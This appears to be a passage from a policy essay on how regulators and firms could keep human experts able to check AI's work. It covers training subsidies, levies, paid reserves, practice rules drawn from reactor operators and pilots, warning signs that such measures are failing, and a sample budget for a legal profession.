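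The cost is much higher if the fund also pays for trainees firms would have hired anyway. Suppose firms take on 240 beginners a year without help and the profession needs 400. If the fund pays for all 400, it spends £800,000 for each extra lawyer. Paying only for trainees above a firm's past intake avoids most of this waste, but it rewards firms that used to train very few.

Britain's experience with levies is discouraging. In 2017 the UK began charging large employers 0.5 percent of their pay bill above £3 million to fund apprenticeships, and the number of people starting apprenticeships fell by about a quarter over the next year. The government changed other apprenticeship rules at the same time, so the levy may not have caused the whole fall. Employers could also spend the money on training existing staff, which doesn't help beginners.

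If the shortage comes from a cap on training places, raising the cap costs less than a subsidy. British radiology has plenty of applicants to fill extra places. But many radiology departments have frozen recruitment, so the extra graduates would also need funded posts.

### When the profession is shrinking

Where demand is fixed, clients will not pay for as many experts as before, so someone else has to pay to keep any extra. One option is a paid reserve of people who have moved to other work but practise enough to return in an emergency. American reactor operators, who must work at least 56 hours a quarter to stay active, offer a rough guide to the cost. At that rate, each person in reserve would practise for 224 hours a year, or 14 percent of a 1,600-hour working year, so seven people could stay in reserve for about the pay of one full-time expert. Nobody knows whether auditors or lawyers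 would keep their skill on so few hours.

Gan and Gan use a simulation with invented values to estimate the cost of a similar requirement, that an organisation always keep enough skill to find at least half the errors if its automated checker fails. The requirement adds no cost with the weakest or the middle checker, because the organisation would have kept that much skill anyway. With the strongest checker, it adds about 15 percent to the cost of errors and upkeep, but the total is still a third lower than with the middle one.

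Minimum staffing rules, such as the requirement for two pilots, cost the full pay of everyone they keep employed. They ensure that someone is there, but not that the person can still do the job.

A regulator could instead require firms to spend part of their savings from AI on deeper checks. In the earlier audit example, AI saved £30,000 per audit. If firms must spend half of that on extra testing by people, they keep three-quarters of their auditors instead of half, and £15,000 per audit is left for the firm or the client. But firms have a reason to understate what AI saves them, so the regulator may find it easier to specify the extra tests.

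### Practice rules for reactor operators

When people stay in the job but lose skill, a regulator can make practice compulsory. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Licenses* requires American reactor operators to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter to stay active. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours on shift under supervision before they can resume the job, including a complete tour of the plant and the procedures for handing over between shifts.

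Every operator must also pass an operating test each year and a written examination every two years. Examiners from the NRC, the nuclear regulator, follow up on the results. Training runs in continuous cycles of up to two years and covers events that most operators will never face. Operators practise a loss of coolant and a loss of electrical power every year, and a fault in an automatic control system every two years. They can do this on a simulator that closely resembles their own control room.

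Nuclear plant operators spend one week in training for every five weeks of work, according to the power company Southern Nuclear (2021). For an expert who costs an employer £96,000 a year, the same share of their time would cost £16,000, before the cost of a simulator. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Worker Training* explains that many plants once had to send staff to simulators run by reactor manufacturers, which limited how much they could practise. Now every plant has ready access to one.

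It is hard to tell how much these rules contribute to safety, because all American power reactors follow them, leaving no comparison group. Evidence from medicine gives some support for using simulators. Gan and Gan cite research in which deliberate practice on simulations taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training.

Some rules measure only how much work people do. American doctors who read mammograms must interpret at least 960 in 24 months, or about 40 a month, under the Code of Federal Regulations. When the government proposed training and experience rules for these doctors, the Federal Register (1996) noted that no continuing test of competence existed. A doctor who reads all 960 with AI gets plenty of practice at working with AI but little at finding cancers alone.

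Counting hours can also distract from whether people learn. The American nuclear industry dropped its own minimum training hours for experienced staff who are not licensed operators so that plants could focus on quality, as NEI's *Non-Licensed Operator/Maintenance and Technical Continuing Training* explains. The Federal Aviation Administration similarly lets airlines replace set hours with training and tests based on what each job requires, as its *Advanced Qualification Program* (2017) describes.

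### What the rule for pilots leaves out

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification* requires airline pilots to have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. Pilots who miss this minimum must make three more under a check pilot's supervision. One of these takeoffs must include a simulated engine failure, and one landing must use an instrument approach to the lowest limits the airline may use. Pilots can make both the regular and the supervised landings in a simulator, and Flying's *Comparing Currency* describes requalifying there as routine.

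The rule sets no minimum for manual flying between takeoff and landing. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) found that the FAA had no method for determining how often pilots flew manually. Senior officials estimated that pilots used automation 90 percent of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported the figure. Of the nine airlines the auditors visited, two had analysed how much their pilots used autopilot, and two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions.

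Tests did not reliably measure manual skill either. A pilot who examined others for the FAA told the auditors that most "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during graded tests, to reduce the chance of a mistake. Asking pilots how much they practise would not have solved the problem. In a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots, described in the audit, 80 percent said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Using only basic instruments, the pilots averaged between 2.4 and 3.2 out of 5 on the manoeuvres tested, where the required score was 4.

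The audit also cites NASA research suggesting that pilots may not be able to apply what they learn in predictable training exercises to a real emergency. Similarly, a contract lawyer who knows that every practice file is missing its liability clause will learn to look for little besides that clause.

The FAA has since required airlines to train and test pilots on flying departures and arrivals manually in a simulator. For everyday flights it relies more on advice. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) recommends practices, and AVweb's *FAA Urges More Stick Time For Airline, Charter Pilots* noted that the draft was not prescriptive. Professions that work on computers could avoid the measurement problem easily, because a drafting tool can record how many contracts each lawyer writes with the AI switched off.

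### Signs that a measure is failing

Any of these measures can look successful in official figures while checking gets worse.

| Measure | How it can fail | Early sign |
|---|---|---|
| Funded training posts | Firms claim for trainees they would have hired anyway, or only let them approve AI drafts | Total intake does not rise, or trainees' unaided scores stop improving |
| More licensed places | Employers cannot afford to hire the extra graduates | Newly qualified people take jobs outside the field |
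| Paid reserve | Members skip practice or cannot leave their other jobs | Few people turn up for an unannounced drill |
| Minimum staffing | The required person is present but has stopped checking | Approvals take seconds, and hardly anything gets rejected |
| Savings spent on deeper checks | Firms use AI for the extra tests or produce more paperwork | Recorded testing grows, but people find no more planted errors |
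| Required practice and simulators | People memorise a familiar set of exercises | Scores are high on repeated cases and low on new ones |
| Unaided tests | Employers prepare people only for the kinds of error in the test | Scores rise, but as many errors as before reach clients |

### Who pays for skills that workers can take with them

Employers have their own reason to keep people skilled, because someone has to do the work when AI fails. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm whose AI does the work better than its employees. Keeping employees involved lowers output now but preserves skill that the firm may need later.

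Suppose AI completes 90 of every 100 contracts correctly, and a lawyer working alone completes 60. With learning and forgetting rates from one of the paper's examples, keeping the lawyer fully involved lowers the total to 88.5 while the AI works. But the following year, the lawyer can complete nine or ten more contracts per 100 alone than if the AI had done everything. If the AI is unavailable 20 percent of the time, the firm on average completes 1.2 fewer contracts per 100 correctly this year and 1.9 more next year. If it is unavailable only 10 percent of the time, the firm completes 1.4 fewer this year and 0.9 more next year, so the loss is larger than the gain.

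A more reliable AI can therefore lead a sensible firm to let its lawyers' skills fade. The calculation leaves out the higher pay a more skilled lawyer would command, which would make practice even less attractive to the firm. It also leaves out any harm that errors do to clients or the public, and that harm is the main argument for requiring more practice than firms would choose.

A firm whose workers can leave invests less in their skill if they care little about how much a job teaches them, because a rival may get the benefit. But firms can compete for workers who care a lot about learning by offering practice. Singh and colleagues find that this competition favours the more skilled among the workers whom AI still outperforms, whereas a firm whose workers cannot leave invests most in the least skilled. Where workers move freely, a practice rule may therefore matter most for the less skilled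 of them.

In one example with two identical firms, one ends up keeping its workers fully involved while the other leaves everything to AI. Workers then move between the firms, so both benefit from skills that only one developed. The firm that trained nobody earns 7.732 per worker, compared with 7.465 for the one that did. But the example assumes an AI that fails 72 percent of the time at first and 48 percent later, so it shows that free-riding can be more profitable, but not how common it would be with reliable AI.

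A levy suits skills that people can easily take to another employer. Reactor operators can move less easily because their licence covers only one plant and expires if they leave their employer. The plant therefore keeps more of the benefit of the training it pays for. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1962 that workers would pay for training in portable skills by accepting lower wages, but beginners often cannot afford to.

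Taxpayers have a reason to contribute when errors would harm people who are neither clients nor employees. Catalini and colleagues propose treating the infrastructure for checking AI as a public good and making firms liable for the risks of unchecked AI. Liability would also make firms less reluctant to maintain a reserve. In Gan and Gan's simulation, the organisation with the strongest checker pays almost 80 percent more to meet the minimum if it bears only 30 percent of the harm from its errors, because it gets less of the benefit.

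### A budget for one profession

Suppose 10,000 lawyers each work 1,600 hours a year at a cost of £96,000, or £60 an hour. They sell a million contracts a year at £960 each, and every contract needs checking. Only 60 percent of the lawyers can find the required share of errors. Each of those lawyers spends 250 hours a year checking, at two hours per contract, so they can check 750,000 contracts a year. Employers have also cut their yearly intake of beginners from 400 to 240.

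The regulator starts by requiring eight hours of testing a year for every lawyer, along with 40 hours of work without AI. Lawyers can still sell that work, but it takes twice as long as it would with AI, so half of those 40 hours are lost. Suppose the practice raises the share of lawyers who can check AI's work from 60 to 70 percent, which allows another 125,000 contracts to be checked. The regulator then pays firms to give their able checkers time to check the remaining 125,000, and funds 160 extra training places a year.

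| Item | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Tests with planted errors | 80,000 hours, plus £1.2 million to prepare the cases | £6.0 million |
| Practice without AI | 200,000 hours of lost work | £12.0 million |
| More time for checking | 250,000 hours | £15.0 million |
| Training posts, from the eighth year | 1,280 trainees at £40,000 each | £51.2 million |
| Total | | £84.2 million |

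The total is 8.8 percent of the profession's pay bill. In the first year it is only about £39 million, because the fund supports 160 trainees instead of 1,280. The trainees do not add to checking capacity until they qualify eight years later.

The least certain assumption is how much people improve with practice. Each percentage point added to the share of able lawyers allows 12,500 more contracts to be checked, which would otherwise take £1.5 million of extra checking time. The £12 million spent on practice is therefore good value if it raises that share by more than eight points. If tests show a gain of only five points, paying for more time is cheaper, unless the share would have fallen further without practice.

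Adding the cost to contracts would raise their price by 8.8 percent. Clients would buy about 12 percent fewer contracts at an elasticity of 1.5, but only 2.5 percent fewer at 0.3. A charge on each sale therefore suits professions with fixed demand, such as audit. In an elastic profession it would eliminate many of the jobs it was meant to protect, so general taxation may be better. The charge would also do less damage if it began just as AI lowered the price, since clients would still pay less than before.

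The extra training posts are the most expensive measure, and whether they are worth paying for depends on the headcount forecast. If demand for lawyers shrinks by 1 percent a year, an intake of 240 is about right and the profession doesn't need the extra posts. The other measures cost £33 million, or 3.4 percent of the pay bill.

### The case against paying for more checkers

AI may make a skill unnecessary before the people learning it have worked long enough to justify the cost of training them. Without that risk, a lawyer who costs £320,000 to train and has a 4 percent chance of leaving each year works for 25 years on average, so each year of work costs £12,800. If there is also a 10 percent chance each year that AI makes the skill unnecessary, and the fund stops paying when that happens, only 43 percent of trainees would qualify in time to use it. Each useful year would cost about £72,000,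 even after the savings from stopping early. Some of what the trainees learned would still be useful elsewhere.

This is a strong argument against subsidising eight-year training in every profession that AI might shrink. It applies less to practice and testing, because a regulator can stop paying for them from one year to the next. Long training subsidies make the most sense where a missed error could be disastrous and no independent checker, human or AI, could take over. If training in those fields ended and the experts turned out to be needed, the shortage would take years to fix.

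Measures to protect checking can also protect the jobs of the people who already do it. Experts are often the best judges of how much checking is necessary, but they also gain from rules that require more of it. A cap on licences, for example, can raise their pay without adding any checkers. Requiring a certain number of licensed lawyers protects those lawyers' jobs even if someone else could find the errors just as well.

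A regulator can reduce this risk by setting a standard for detecting errors and letting anyone who passes an unaided test do the checking. It could also accept an AI checker shown to miss different errors from the first system. Gan and Gan add that an organisation may not need a human reserve if it can safely delay decisions or suspend the service until its checker works again. For example, a law firm that can hold contracts back for two days has little reason to pay for lawyers on standby, but this exception doesn't apply to an airliner in flight.
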